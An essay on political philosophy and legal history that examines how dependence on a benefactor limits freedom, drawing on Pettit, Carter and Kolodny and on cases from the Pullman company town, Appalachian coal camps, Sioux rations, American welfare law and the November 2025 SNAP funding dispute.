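On this view, the harm of dependence is a risk, so one can estimate its size. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that the donor permanently stops a resident's payments. The chance that the payments continue for fifty years is 0.99 to the fiftieth power, or about 60.5 per cent, so the chance that they stop during that time is about 39.5 per cent. Suppose also that the yearly chance is 5 per cent for residents who criticize him.

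| Yearly chance that payments stop | Chance that they stop within 50 years | Expected number of payments | Expected income over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50 | $1,000,000 |
| 1% (quiet residents) | 39.5% | 39.1 | $782,000 |
| 5% (critics) | 92.3% | 17.5 | $351,000 |

Criticizing the donor therefore costs a resident about 431,000 dollars in expected income. A fund island with a 1 per cent yearly chance of a ruinous crash would match the middle row, but its residents would lose nothing by speaking out. The risk account can thus explain subjection as well as insecurity, if it includes how people's actions change the risk.

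Carter goes further and claims that the republican and pure negative ideas, though different, lead to the same judgements about how free people are and which institutions would make them freer. Moen agrees about Pettit's version of the republican idea, because laws that protect people against interference they have not authorized also promote pure negative freedom. A contract that bound the donor would satisfy both sides. Moen thinks republicans could reach different conclusions only by tolerating more kinds of interference in exchange for firmer protection against the rest. They would then have to shape citizens' preferences to make them committed to upholding that protection, and he doubts that this is compatible with the variety of ways of life in a modern society.

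### What remains if the chance is zero

The two views differ most clearly over a donor who will certainly never stop giving. But if he is certain to continue because he has put fifty years of payments into a trust that he cannot revoke, he has no power left over the islanders, and he does not limit their freedom on either view. They may still have complaints about debt and standing.

The donor might instead keep the power to stop giving but be certain not to use it, whatever the islanders do. Kramer describes a gentle giant who is strong enough to subjugate his whole community but has no wish to, and prefers to live alone. If the giant is certain to leave people in peace, Kramer sees no reason to call them less free than they would be if he were weak. The same reasoning applies to the donor who will never stop giving.

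Pettit replies that people have reason to be concerned about another's power over them as well as the probability that he will use it. They will worry more as interference becomes more likely, but they will object to the power however unlikely interference is. But if the probability were zero, it is hard to see what there would be to worry about. The remaining complaint would be that an islander has her income by the donor's permission. This is the same disagreement as the one about the carefree islander, and calculating the risk more precisely would not resolve it.

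Such certainty is very rare, however. The islanders cannot inspect the donor's character as they can a trust deed, and over fifty years he may change his mind or leave his fortune to a less generous heir. They could test him by asking him to sign away the power to stop giving. If he was certain never to use it, he would lose almost nothing by signing. If he refused, he might want to keep the money available for an emergency elsewhere, or to be able to respond if the islanders disappointed him, and in either case there was always some chance that he would stop. With nearly any real benefactor, then, the objection to the power and the objection to the risk support the same contract, and recipients can ask for it without first deciding whether Pettit or Carter is right.

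### Whether a majority always dominates

A definition of domination that includes unused power may be too broad. Keith Dowding pointed out that some coalition of other people could always stop any given individual from doing what she wants. If that is domination, everybody is dominated all the time and it makes little sense to complain about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the problem of "cheap domination".

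Pettit and Christian List argued in 2011 that a group can dominate only if it is organized to act on shared aims. In 2017 Thomas Simpson objected that this claim undermines another part of republican theory. Republicans say that citizens' power to resist a government keeps it in check, but protesting crowds are often not organized in this way. Simpson reasoned that if such a loosely organized public has enough power to control a state, it also has enough to dominate any one of its members.

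Lovett and Pettit's reply, published in 2019, depends on what the members of a group can expect of one another. The students in a lecture hall could drive out their professor by acting together, but a student who charged the lectern could not expect the others to follow. Pettit contrasts them with hostile racist customers in a café, each of whom knows that the rest would back him if he told a newcomer to get out. These customers dominate the newcomer before anyone has spoken. The students may come to have such power over the professor, but they do not have it now.

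The philosopher Niko Kolodny, who has raised a version of Simpson's objection, responds that people are likely to discover any power they have in common. Pettit grants this, but says it makes domination likely in the future and does not mean that people are dominated now.

The reply works well for the professor but less well for a minority on the fund island. An election lets any majority act together without its members first having to trust one another to join a revolt. If 51 per cent of residents can vote to end payments to the northern village, they already have power over it, however friendly they are. Pettit says much the same of a local council with the power to discriminate against one quarter of a town. He adds that even a team of lifeguards would dominate bathers if it had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. To protect the northern village, the fund's rule would have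 to bind the majority as well as the trustees, perhaps by requiring equal payments to everyone.

### Kolodny on inferiority

Kolodny argues in *The Pecking Order* (2023) that people object to having a master because it sets them beneath another person in a social hierarchy, and that republicans have misidentified this objection. On Pettit's summary of the book, one person can be set beneath another when the other has power over her, has more power than she does over third parties, or receives more regard than she does for no good reason. The donor might be superior to an islander in all three ways if he could end her income, had more influence with the council, and received deference that his neighbours did not receive for equally decent conduct.

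As Pettit reads him, Kolodny thinks that a difference in power amounts to subordination only when it affects the parties' conduct or attitudes. The stronger party may use his power or welcome having it, or the weaker may submit out of fear or out of gratitude that the stronger has not used it. Such gratitude is familiar to people who live on gifts. An islander who thanks the donor each January for continuing to give acknowledges that the donor could have stopped. Kolodny also allows that an inequality may be unobjectionable if it is brief, confined to one part of life, easy to escape or part of a deeper relationship between equals. If a friend pays someone's rent for two months after a fire, the inequality between them would meet several of these conditions.

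Kolodny and Pettit disagree about benefactors that are not individual people. Kolodny considers it a kind of category mistake to rank a person below a collective body. On his view, if a foundation replaced the donor and had the same discretion, the islanders could perhaps be inferior to its director, but not to the foundation. On Pettit's view, the foundation would dominate them just as the donor did. Pettit's view is more plausible here, because the island's editor would have the same reason as before to drop a critical article. Kolodny's view is more plausible for the pensioner whose neighbours call her a scrounger, because she has a complaint even though nobody can interfere with her income.

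Pettit also infers that either party could presumably end subordination, as Kolodny describes it, without reducing the donor's ability to stop the payments. The donor could refuse to use or endorse his power, or the islanders could refuse to submit. Pettit adds that a slave's main complaint is surely that he is at his master's mercy, and only secondarily that other people rank him lower as a result. That seems right about slaves, but less obviously right about people who live on the gifts of a remote and very reliable donor. They may rarely think about his power to stop giving, but notice every year that they are expected to thank him.

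## Company towns and reservation rations

In the late nineteenth century, many American workers rented their homes from the firm that employed them, and many Native Americans lived on food that the federal government issued. In both cases one supplier controlled most necessities, as on the donor island, but leaving a reservation was much harder than leaving a company town. A carpenter who disliked his company town could look for work in the next city, but a Sioux hunter who surrendered to the army in 1876 could not, because the government that now fed him had taken his horse and rifle.

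### Pullman in good times

In 1880 the Pullman Palace Car Company, which made and ran railway sleeping cars, began building a town for its workers about ten miles from Chicago. The economist Richard Ely visited for ten days and described the town in *Pullman* (1885). More than 8,000 people lived in brick houses with water and gas, on clean streets lined with young trees. A five-room cottage rented for $17 a month, and Ely put rents at about three-fifths of those in Chicago. Wages matched those nearby, and men hurt at work usually received full pay while they recovered. The yearly death rate was about 7 per thousand, against 15 in the rest of the surrounding township, though a new town full of working-age people would have had fewer deaths anyway.

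Ely called the town's arrangement "benevolent, well wishing feudalism". The company owned all the land and buildings, could end any lease on ten days' notice without giving a reason, and employed about three-quarters of the town's workers. The town had no newspaper. When a Baptist minister spoke up for an evicted family, his congregation left him one by one. Ely could not find a single resident who would criticize the company in print under his own name. To learn what people thought, he took his wife's boots to one shoemaker after another to have buttons sewn on, and talked to them as they worked. The company disapproved when some men wanted to set up a fund to insure one another against accidents. It also discouraged a woman from founding a charity, for fear that outsiders would think the town had paupers.

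Few of the people Ely described were deprived, except the unskilled labourers, perhaps a quarter of the population, who earned $1.30 a day and struggled after paying the rent. Their problem was low pay, which a different landlord would not have fixed. Low pay does not explain the residents' silence, however, because well-paid mechanics who had no complaint about their wages kept silent too. Ely did not show that the company punished critics. He reported that residents believed it had spies and that few were willing to test that belief, which is the kind of subjection found on the donor island.

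Ely wrote that residents could avoid the company's power "only by emigration". Moving away was easy in some ways. Chicago was a short train ride away, and people came and went so often that one woman described living there as "camping out". But leaving was expensive because similar housing cost more elsewhere. If Ely's estimate of rents was right, a $17 cottage would have cost about $28 in Chicago, so a family that moved had to pay another $11 a month or live somewhere worse. He noted that many who left dissatisfied came back because they missed what they had grown used to, much as Blau's later work would suggest.

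### The wage cuts and the strike

Ely had warned that even well-meaning capitalists would abuse unlimited power under pressure. After a depression began in 1893, the company cut wages but not rents. President Cleveland later appointed a Strike Commission to investigate the resulting dispute. In extracts from its report in the Illinois State Museum's *In a House Divided, 1850-1890*, the commissioners describe the company's position that wages and rents were separate matters, so its reasons for cutting wages as an employer had no bearing on the rent it charged as a landlord.

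People can easily underestimate the effect of a fixed rent. Suppose a mechanic earned $2.50 a day, worked 24 days a month and rented a cottage for $17 a month. The size of the wage cut in the table is only an illustration.

| Situation | Monthly pay | Left after rent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the depression | $60.00 | $43.00 |
| Pay cut by 25% | $45.00 | $28.00 |
| Same cut, with work on half the days | $22.50 | $5.50 |

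In *The Pullman strike, 1894*, Brecher quotes a local minister who said that men had one to six dollars left for two weeks after paying rent. One of the men had framed a pay cheque for two cents.

George Pullman replied that the houses had returned only 3.82 per cent on the company's investment in each of the last two years, well below the 6 per cent minimum that Ely had reported the company expected. In *The Strike at Pullman*, a statement of the company's case, he added that only a third of the shop employees were tenants, and that he could not let an outsider decide whether the shops should run at a loss. But the company as a whole was doing well enough to have lowered its rents. According to the United States Strike Commission's *Pullman's Palace Car Company*, dividends rose from $2.5 million to $2.9 million in the year to July 1894, while the wage bill fell from $7.2 million to $4.5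 million. The fall in wages overstates the cut in pay, because the shops were shut for the last weeks of that year.

Much of the hardship was deprivation that would have occurred whoever owned the houses, since an ordinary landlord might also have refused to lower the rent in a depression. It was worse because the company owned both the houses and the jobs. The commissioners found that rents were 20 to 25 per cent higher than for similar housing nearby, leaving aside the town's appearance and sanitation. Ely's more favourable comparison had probably included those advantages. Two-thirds of the workforce already lived elsewhere, and the remaining tenants could have moved too. The Commission concluded that they stayed because they expected the company to favour its own tenants when work was short. A landlord with no jobs to give out would have had to reduce the rent or lose these tenants.

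In March 1894 the workers tried to organize for the first time in the town's history, and many joined the American Railway Union. According to the Newberry Library's *In the Shops*, managers refused to negotiate with a workers' committee and fired three of its members, and three thousand people then walked out on 11 May. The company laid off the 600 who had stayed and closed the shops until August. Union members around the country then refused to handle trains that included Pullman cars. This was a coalition in Emerson's sense, and it had considerable leverage because it could stop the railways. Federal injunctions and troops broke the boycott in July. Afterwards, the company required anyone who wanted work to leave the union.

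In its *Report on the Chicago Strike of June–July, 1894*, the Strike Commission urged employers to consult their workers and to give reasons when they cut wages. Doing so might have prevented some bitterness at Pullman, but the company would still have decided whether to cut them.

### The ruling against a company-owned town

The attorney general of Illinois sued to have the Pullman company's charter revoked. In *People ex rel. Moloney v. Pullman's Palace-Car Co.*, the Supreme Court of Illinois ruled in October 1898, with three justices dissenting, that the company had no right to own the town. The charter allowed the company to make, sell and operate railway cars, and to hold whatever land that business needed. The company argued that it had needed the houses, because there had been no more than 25 dwellings within two miles of the site and skilled men would not come without homes. The majority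 answered that builders and shopkeepers would soon have arrived if the company had left them room.

The judges objected to a single corporation owning a town's streets, schools, churches, shops and homes, which they thought incompatible with American institutions. They accepted that the company's motives may have been partly benevolent, and they did not find that it had overcharged or mistreated anyone. Their objection is close to the republican complaint about unchecked power, although they formally ruled only that the company had exceeded its charter. The company sold the houses over the following decade. Residents could then quarrel with a landlord without offending their employer, but the company could still dismiss them.

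### Coal camps

Coal operators in remote Appalachian valleys could plausibly claim that nobody else would build housing there. A miner's house usually came with the job, and he had to leave it when the job ended. Courts in West Virginia often treated him as an employee living on his employer's premises, so he had no right to the notice a tenant could demand. In a strike, he could therefore lose his wages and his home together. At Matewan, West Virginia, in 1920, private detectives evicted the families of miners who had joined the union, and ten people died in the gunfight that followed.

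Operators also ran stores and issued scrip, a private currency that usually took the form of metal tokens, according to ADP's *Coal company scrip paid to miners often left them deep in debt*. A miner could typically draw scrip against his wages before payday and spend it at the company store, while other shops accepted it at a discount or not at all. In the popular picture, the store overcharged him until he owed too much to leave.

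Historians disagree about how accurate this is. According to *Accounting for Coal Miners in West Virginia*, David Corbin relied on miners' testimony and concluded that operators exploited them, whereas the economic historian Price Fishback used wider economic data and concluded that operators did not. In *Did Coal Miners "Owe Their Souls to the Company Store"?* (1986), Fishback found that prices at company stores in non-union areas were generally similar to those at independent stores nearby. He also found that most miners were not in debt to the store and did not receive all their pay in scrip.

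Fishback's explanation is that mines competed for workers. If a family spends $40 a month at a store that charges 10 per cent more than its rivals, the miner loses about $4 a month and has a reason to move to another mine. His employer must lower the prices, raise his pay by the same amount, or rely on the cost of moving to keep him. Fishback thought that higher wages may have made up for higher prices at isolated mines. He also found that conditions varied with how tight the labour market was. Competition would have protected miners least in a slump, when they most needed protection.

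Competition protects people better against high prices than against eviction. A store that charges everyone the same price must keep it low enough to satisfy the miners most willing to leave, which also benefits an injured man who cannot move. But an operator can evict a union organizer and keep everyone else, and moving would not have helped the organizer much if neighbouring mines also refused to hire union men. So Fishback's evidence is a good answer to the charge that company stores routinely impoverished miners, but it does not settle whether miners could safely oppose the company. Corbin's witnesses may be a better guide to that, although people who testify about a bitter dispute are not a random sample.

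### United Fruit in Costa Rica

A similar pattern appears in the history of the United Fruit Company, the American banana firm that dominated parts of Central America. In *Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development* (2022), Méndez and Van Patten compared places on either side of the boundary of the company's former land in Costa Rica, at points where the boundary's position was unrelated to how well people would otherwise have lived. In census data from 1973 to 2011, living standards were higher on the company's side, and the advantage lasted.

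Company documents suggest this was because the firm had trouble attracting and keeping enough workers, so it spent heavily on schools and health facilities. Méndez and Van Patten found that it invested more where workers were more mobile. In an earlier research brief on the same work, they wrote that such a company can have a negative effect on local people where they cannot easily move. Commenting on the paper in *Multinationals, Monopsony and Local Development*, the economist Natalia Ramondo (2020) wrote that mobility and an attractive alternative offset the firm's power as an employer.

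United Fruit had to offer decent conditions to get the workers it wanted, and Pullman's managers built good houses for the same reason. But the people of Pullman were still afraid to criticize the company. Having other options can get recipients better conditions from a benefactor without giving them any say over those conditions, and census records of living standards would not show whether they had a say.

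### How the Sioux came to depend on rations

In *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court begins its history with the Treaty of Fort Laramie of 1868. The United States reserved a large territory for the Sioux, including the Black Hills of South Dakota, and agreed that they could give up no part of it unless three-quarters of the adult men signed. The treaty promised the Sioux food for four years while they took up farming. They also kept the right to hunt on certain lands outside the reservation for as long as there were enough buffalo "to justify the chase". At first they had both a legal claim to rations and another way to feed themselves, but the claim ran out in 1872, and commercial hunters had all but wiped out the northern bison herd by the mid-1880s.

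An army expedition found gold in the Black Hills in 1874. The government offered $6 million for the hills or $400,000 a year in rent. Sioux leaders asked for $70 million, and the talks collapsed. President Grant secretly decided that the army should stop keeping miners out. In December 1875 officials ordered Sioux hunters to return to the reservation by the end of January or be treated as hostile, although the winter was too severe for them to comply. The army then went to war with them. The Sioux defeated Custer at the Little Bighorn in June 1876, but those who later surrendered lost their weapons and horses. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote that this left them "completely dependent for survival on rations".

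Congress kept paying for food after the entitlement expired, spending more than $1 million in each of the next two years, but it was free to stop. In August 1876 it passed what the ABA Journal's *Aug. 15, 1876* calls the "Sell or Starve" Act, which cut off money for food unless the Sioux gave up the Black Hills and their hunting grounds outside the reservation. A commission under George Manypenny arrived the next month with a treaty already written and reminded the chiefs that the government no longer owed them food. Only about 10 per cent of the adult men signed, but Congress enacted the terms in February 1877.

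The Sioux had hardly any of Blau's ways to avoid complying left. The government had cut off their other source of food by stopping the hunting and ruled out force by taking their weapons, and nobody can do without food. They could only offer something in return, and they had their land, which Congress wanted. A Pullman worker who rejected his employer's terms could at least offer his skills to another firm.

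The Sioux were also deprived. The Court of Claims, a federal court that heard claims against the government, later wrote of the duress practised on the "starving Sioux". But even if the Sioux had never gone hungry, Congress could have taken the Black Hills by credibly threatening to stop their rations. A relief shipment would have fed them for a season, but Congress could have made the same demand when the food ran out.

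### Rations for work, schooling and obedience

After using food to obtain land, the government used it to change how people lived. An 1875 statute had already required agents, the officials in charge of reservations, to make able-bodied men between 18 and 45 work for the value of the supplies they received. The 1877 Act applied similar terms to the Sioux. Once the government had provided schools, it would issue rations for healthy children between six and fourteen only if they attended regularly. Families settled on land fit for farming would receive food only if they worked, with exceptions for the old and the sick.

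In 1883 the Commissioner of Indian Affairs issued rules for reservation courts that made the sun dance, a major religious ceremony of the plains, an offence. A dancer could lose up to ten days' rations for a first conviction, and for a later one could lose fifteen to thirty days' rations or be imprisoned. A man who took more than one wife lost all right to rations for as long as the marriage continued. In 1893 Congress gave the Secretary of the Interior discretion to stop rations for children who had not been to school.

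Congress partly recognized the danger in the mid-1890s, when it barred officials from withholding rations to get parents to agree to send a child away from the reservation. But an agent might be many days' journey from any court, and a family that needed food within days could not wait for a judgment.

These rules did two kinds of harm. A dancer who went ten days without rations suffered deprivation. A family that stayed away from the ceremony and ate normally lost part of its religious life because someone else controlled the food, and a nutritional survey would not have detected that loss. Most of the conditions were written down and known in advance, which makes the power behind them less arbitrary by Lovett's definition. But this did little to help people who had no vote on the rules and could not get food elsewhere. Removing the agent's discretion, the fourth of Goodin's conditions,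 would have protected them from a spiteful agent but not from conditions set by Congress.

### Wards of the government

The legal defence of this power rested on a comparison with guardianship. A ward is a person, typically a child, whose property and affairs the law places in someone else's care. In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), the Cherokee asked the Supreme Court to stop Georgia from imposing its laws on their territory. Chief Justice John Marshall held that the tribe could not sue there as a foreign state. He called the tribes "domestic dependent nations" and said their relation to the United States resembled that of a ward to a guardian. Marshall used "dependent" to describe a weaker nation under a stronger one's protection, not a nation living on handouts. Most Cherokee at the time fed themselves by farming.

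The Court later combined the two meanings in *United States v. Kagama* (1886). It observed that tribes depended on the United States largely for their daily food, and reasoned that their weakness gave the government a duty to protect them and, with it, power over them. It admitted that the government had caused much of this weakness. The argument makes some sense for an orphan, whose need the guardian did not cause, but is much less convincing when the guardian did, because a government could then gain authority over people by making them helpless.

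An ordinary guardian must also answer to a court for how he manages the ward's property. *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903) largely removed that check on the government. Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued to stop the government from breaking up a reservation in what is now Oklahoma, because an 1867 treaty required the consent of three-quarters of the adult men. The Court ruled that Congress could override the treaty and that judges must presume Congress had acted in good faith. It described disposing of the land as a mere change in how the tribe's property was invested. Congress understood what the decision allowed, and in 1904, 1907 and 1910 it passed acts concerning the Rosebud Sioux reservation without the three-quarters consent that an 1868 treaty required, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in a later case.

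### A price treated as charity

The guardianship comparison also affected what the Sioux could claim for the Black Hills. Congress owed a fair price if it had bought the hills or taken them for public use, but it might owe nothing further if it had acted as a guardian managing a ward's property. The Sioux could not sue until Congress passed a special law in 1920. In 1942 the Court of Claims dismissed their case, holding that their complaint about the adequacy of the price was a moral claim that the Constitution did not protect.

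At more than $1 million a year, the rations would have cost the government more than its $6 million offer within about six years, and more than the $17.1 million at which the courts later valued the hills within about eighteen. By expense alone, they were not obviously a bad price. But some of the rations only replaced food the Sioux had hunted for themselves until the government stopped them. And in 1974 the Indian Claims Commission, which Congress had set up to hear tribal grievances, found no sign that Congress had ever tried to relate the value of the food to the value of the land.

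The terms of the rations were also more like those of relief than of a sale. Under the 1877 Act, the rations would continue only as long as the Sioux needed them to survive, so a family that succeeded at farming could expect less for the same land. A seller ordinarily gets the full price even if he prospers, and he doesn't have to send his children to school to collect it. Income from ownership need not fall when the owner earns more, either. The Eastern Cherokee later received dividends from their own casino whether or not they had jobs.

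Treating the food as charity made the Sioux seem indebted to the government. Congress was already impatient with them for failing to support themselves, and people who think they are giving alms may feel entitled to gratitude and improvement in return. But if the food was part of the price of the Black Hills, the government owed it to the Sioux and was behind on its payments. As the supposed benefactor, the government also had the power to decide whether the food counted as a gift.

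In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld a ruling that Congress had taken the land and must pay for it. *Lone Wolf* had presumed that Congress acted in good faith, but the Court refused to do so and said that judges had to examine the historical record. The Sioux were already entitled to about $17.5 million, without interest, for the government's dishonourable dealing. The taking also entitled them to interest at 5 per cent a year from 1877, which on $17.1 million comes to about $88 million over 103 years. The Sioux refused the money because they wanted the Black Hills back and had never agreed to sell them.

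## Legal rights to benefits and benefits given at discretion

The Sioux argued for decades that the government owed them what it claimed to give as charity. By the 1960s many other Americans depended on things that the law treated as favours. Charles Reich (1964), a Yale law professor, pointed out in *The New Property* that American governments had spent about $165 billion in 1961, when personal income totalled $416 billion. Among these favours he counted welfare payments, public jobs, contracts, and licences to practise medicine, drive a taxi or run a television station. He argued that officials who could withdraw these things at will could control people who had broken no law.

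### Reich's argument

One of Reich's examples was George Anastaplo, who passed the Illinois bar examination in 1950. In his application he wrote, closely following the Declaration of Independence, that people may abolish a government that becomes destructive of their rights. The committee that vetted new lawyers then asked whether he was a Communist. He refused to answer on principle, and the committee kept him out of the profession solely for refusing. It did not have to prove anything against him, because he needed a licence that it could withhold.

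Poor families had even less protection, and those that feared losing their income were unlikely to insist on a warrant. Reich quoted a report in which two welfare investigators knocked at three in the morning, pushed past a boy at the door and searched for his absent father.

Courts had often accepted such practices because they regarded benefits as gratuities. They reasoned that a government, like a private giver, could stop giving whenever it liked and could attach any condition to a benefit it was free to refuse. A New York court told one claimant that by accepting charity he had consented to the terms of the law that provided it.

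Whether a condition takes something away therefore depends on what the recipient already had a right to. MacKay (2019), in *Basic Income, Cash Transfers, and Welfare State Paternalism*, considers someone who repays a $50 debt with a bookshop gift card. This arguably limits the creditor's liberty, because she was entitled to cash. The same card would not limit her liberty if it were a birthday present. The donor's yearly payments raised the same question about what the recipient was entitled to.

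Reich answered that ordinary property also began as a grant from the state. Settlers got land under the Homestead Act of 1862 on condition that they lived on and farmed it, yet nobody regards their descendants' farms as a favour. He wanted the law to treat benefits and licences the same way. Officials would have to give reasons and hold hearings, and conditions would have to be relevant to the benefit's purpose. The government might have to pay compensation if the public interest required it to take a benefit from someone who had done nothing wrong.

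The comparison with property could also be used against property owners. Law & Liberty's *Brennan's Best or the Court's Worst?* objects to the idea that all property exists only because government creates and permits it. A government convinced that farms and pensions have the same origin might decide to protect farms less. Reich's case is stronger where he relies on what property does, which is let people defy a majority without losing their livelihood.

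### Nestor's pension

Reich thought the most important decision on government benefits was *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960). Ephram Nestor immigrated to the United States from Bulgaria in 1913, and he and his employers paid Social Security taxes from 1936 until he became eligible for a pension in 1955. He had belonged to the Communist Party from 1933 to 1939, when membership was legal. Congress later made past membership a ground for deportation, and in 1954 it ended the pensions of people deported on that ground. The government deported Nestor in 1956 and stopped his pension, which was $55.60 a month according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

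The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against him. It said a worker's pension depended on his record of earnings, not on the taxes he had paid, so he had no "accrued property right" of the kind an annuity holder has. The Social Security Act also reserved Congress's right to alter or repeal any part of it. The Constitution would forbid only a cut that was "utterly lacking in rational justification". The Court suggested that Congress might reasonably stop paying people who would spend the money abroad. It accepted that the law left out others to whom the same reasoning applied.

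The judges had a good reason to let Congress adjust pensions. If four workers support each pensioner, a pension of $1,200 a month costs each worker $300, but if the number falls to two, each pays $600. A legislature that could never reduce a promised pension would have to tax those workers or cut something else. This reason supports cuts that apply to all pensioners, or to all in similar circumstances, but it gives little support to a law that singles out former Communists. A rule against singling people out would have protected Nestor while still letting Congress balance the accounts.

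### Unconstitutional conditions

In *Sherbert v. Verner* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court restricted the conditions a state could attach to a benefit. Adele Sherbert's employer in South Carolina fired her because she would not work on Saturday, the sabbath of Seventh-day Adventists. Middle Tennessee State University reports that the state then refused her unemployment benefits because she had turned down Saturday work with three other employers. The Court held that the refusal burdened her religion just as a fine for Saturday worship would. South Carolina worried that people would invent religious objections, but according to the Berkley Center's *Sherbert v. Verner*, the Court thought this unlikely and believed the state could deal with it by other means.

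The decision applied the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, under which a government may not require people to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit, even one it has no duty to offer. The Supreme Court had reasoned in 1926 that if a state could demand one such right in return for a favour, it could demand them all. In 1958 it applied similar reasoning to a tax exemption that California denied to people who engaged in certain kinds of political speech.

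The doctrine partly avoids the question of who owns the benefit. If Sherbert would otherwise have received $30 a week, denying her the benefit and fining her $30 a week both make her $30 a week poorer for keeping the Sabbath. The pressure on her is the same whether or not anyone calls the money a gift. This is close to Pettit's point that an offer people are in no position to refuse can work like a penalty.

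The doctrine protects only constitutional rights, however, and courts do not always apply it generously. It would have made punishing a Sioux dancer for a religious ceremony by stopping rations harder, but it would not ordinarily prevent a government from requiring recipients to work. In *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990), the Court allowed Oregon to deny unemployment benefits to two men who had lost their jobs for taking peyote at a Native American Church ceremony, because a general criminal law banned the drug.

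### A hearing before payments stop

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court gave welfare recipients the right to be heard before losing their benefits. Twenty named plaintiffs in New York City had challenged the way officials ended their aid. One of them, Juan DeJesus, lost his payments for refusing treatment for drug addiction, although he said he did not use drugs. The city restored his payments the day after he sued, but the record did not show that anyone had determined whether he used drugs.

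Under the city's revised procedure, a caseworker who doubted that someone was eligible had to discuss those doubts with the recipient and then get a supervisor's agreement. The recipient was sent a letter with reasons and had seven days to ask a higher official for a review. She could send that official a written statement, but could not appear in person or question anyone who had given evidence against her. If she lost, payments stopped at once, and she could get a full hearing only afterwards. If she won that hearing, she would receive back payments. State rules required officials to hold the hearing within ten working days and decide within another twelve, but the state's side conceded that officials did not meet these limits.

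The Court decided by five votes to three that a hearing had to take place before welfare benefits were ended. Recipients had to be able to speak to the official deciding their case, question adverse witnesses and bring a lawyer if they could get one. The official had to be impartial and give reasons. The majority called welfare a statutory entitlement for people who qualified, and cited Reich in a footnote suggesting that welfare might be more like property than a gratuity.

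The Court required a hearing before payments stopped because people on welfare had nothing else to live on. Back payments can make up the missing sum, but they do not feed a child during the weeks before a hearing or undo an eviction. Someone looking for food every day also finds it hard to prepare a case. The Court therefore gave more protection to people who depended more heavily on the payments, and said that a contractor or taxpayer who lost a government benefit would not usually face the same emergency.

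### Home visits and the balancing test

The next year, *Wyman v. James* (1971) showed that a hearing gave recipients little protection against a rule they objected to. Barbara James, who received aid for her young son in New York, refused to let a caseworker visit her home but offered to supply information elsewhere. After a hearing, the official ruled that her refusal was a proper reason to stop the aid. The Supreme Court upheld the visiting rule by six votes to three. It said that the visit was not a search in the constitutional sense, and that it would be reasonable even if it were. James could refuse the visit with no penalty other than losing her payments.

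The majority compared the public to a private donor who naturally wants to know how people use his charity, although *Goldberg* had treated similar payments as an entitlement. Justice William Douglas asked in dissent whether the Court would have taken the same view of a rich farmer paid not to grow crops. The majority had a serious argument, since the state gave the money for the child's benefit and a caseworker might notice neglect. But the rule applied even without any sign of neglect, and parents who were not poor might also mistreat their children.

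In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court limited the right to a hearing before payments stopped. George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 officials relied on medical reports and a questionnaire to decide that he was no longer disabled, and ended his payments. The Court held that a hearing afterwards was enough, and said that judges should weigh three things:

- how much the person stands to lose
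- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a wrong decision, and how much a further safeguard would help
- the government's interests, including the cost of the safeguard

Suppose an agency plans to stop payments of $200 a month to 1,000 people, and is wrong about 80 of them. If it gives all 1,000 a hearing first, it makes only 30 mistakes. The hearings cost $150 each, or $150,000 in total, and delay the decisions by two months, during which the 920 people who are not eligible receive another $368,000. The agency therefore spends $518,000 to spare 50 people a wrongful interruption, or $10,360 per person. This may seem too much if those people have savings and will be repaid later, but reasonable if they would lose their homes.

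In Mathews v. Eldridge, the Court thought a disabled worker was less likely to be destitute than someone on welfare, because disability benefits did not depend on need and the worker might have other income or be able to apply for welfare. It also thought officials could usually judge a medical condition from documents. Both points are sensible as generalizations, but a test based on the average claimant can fail individual claimants. Eldridge himself lost his house to foreclosure and had his furniture repossessed, and a typical claimant waited more than a year for a final decision.

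### What Congress can take away

A right to a hearing protects people from an official who applies the law wrongly, but not from a change in the law that ends their benefit. Reich saw this problem and conceded that legislatures would have to impose most limits on themselves, since the Constitution set only a minimum.

In 1996, Congress repealed the main programme at issue in *Goldberg*, Aid to Families with Dependent Children, and replaced it with grants to states called Temporary Assistance for Needy Families. Congress declared that the new law did not entitle any individual or family to assistance. States could decide who qualified, but generally could not use federal money to support a family for more than five years. Some courts have still required hearings where a state's own rules specify who must receive aid. But a parent who has used up the permitted time can win a procedural challenge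 and still receive no aid.

The number of recipients fell by more than half by 2000, partly because of a strong economy and larger tax credits for low-paid workers. The federal government fixed the main grant at about $16.5 billion a year, and inflation has since cut its value by about half. David Super's *A New New Property* (2013) argues that procedural rights have done little to give poor people the security that property owners have, and that repeated cuts have left poor people with less power.

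Political support can protect recipients better than a legal right. Goodin (1998), in *More Than Anyone Bargained For*, recalls that Social Security has been called the "third rail" of American politics because touching it ends a politician's career. *Nestor* left pensioners with weak legal protection against Congress, but they are numerous, they vote, and most workers expect to join them. Poor single parents had a stronger right to a hearing but much less political influence.

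A constitution can bind the legislature as well. The American Constitution forbids Congress to reduce a federal judge's salary while the judge is in office. Reich quoted a line Alexander Hamilton wrote about judges, that "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will". A judge with no other income needs the government's money as much as a pensioner does, but can rule against the government without risking that salary. The protection is incomplete, because Congress can still let inflation erode a salary by refusing to raise it.

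### The food benefits of November 2025

An entitlement can go unpaid even when Congress has not repealed it. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps about 42 million Americans buy food. Federal law entitles eligible households to these benefits, but Congress must still provide the money. When a dispute over spending shut down much of the government in October 2025, the Department of Agriculture announced that it would not pay November's benefits.

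According to Castanet's *Judges order Trump administration to use emergency reserves for SNAP payments*, SNAP cost about $8 billion a month, or roughly $190 per recipient. The Department of Agriculture said it could not legally use a reserve of about $5 billion to fund the programme, although it had planned to do so before the shutdown. On 31 October, federal judges in Massachusetts and Rhode Island each ruled that it had to use the reserve. The administration then offered payments based on 65 per cent of the usual maximum.

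That reduction cut many working families' benefits by a larger percentage than it cut the maximum. A household's benefit is the maximum for its size minus 30 per cent of its net income. If the maximum is $900 and a family's income reduces its benefit to $450, cutting the maximum by 35 per cent, to $585, lowers the family's benefit by 70 per cent, to $135.

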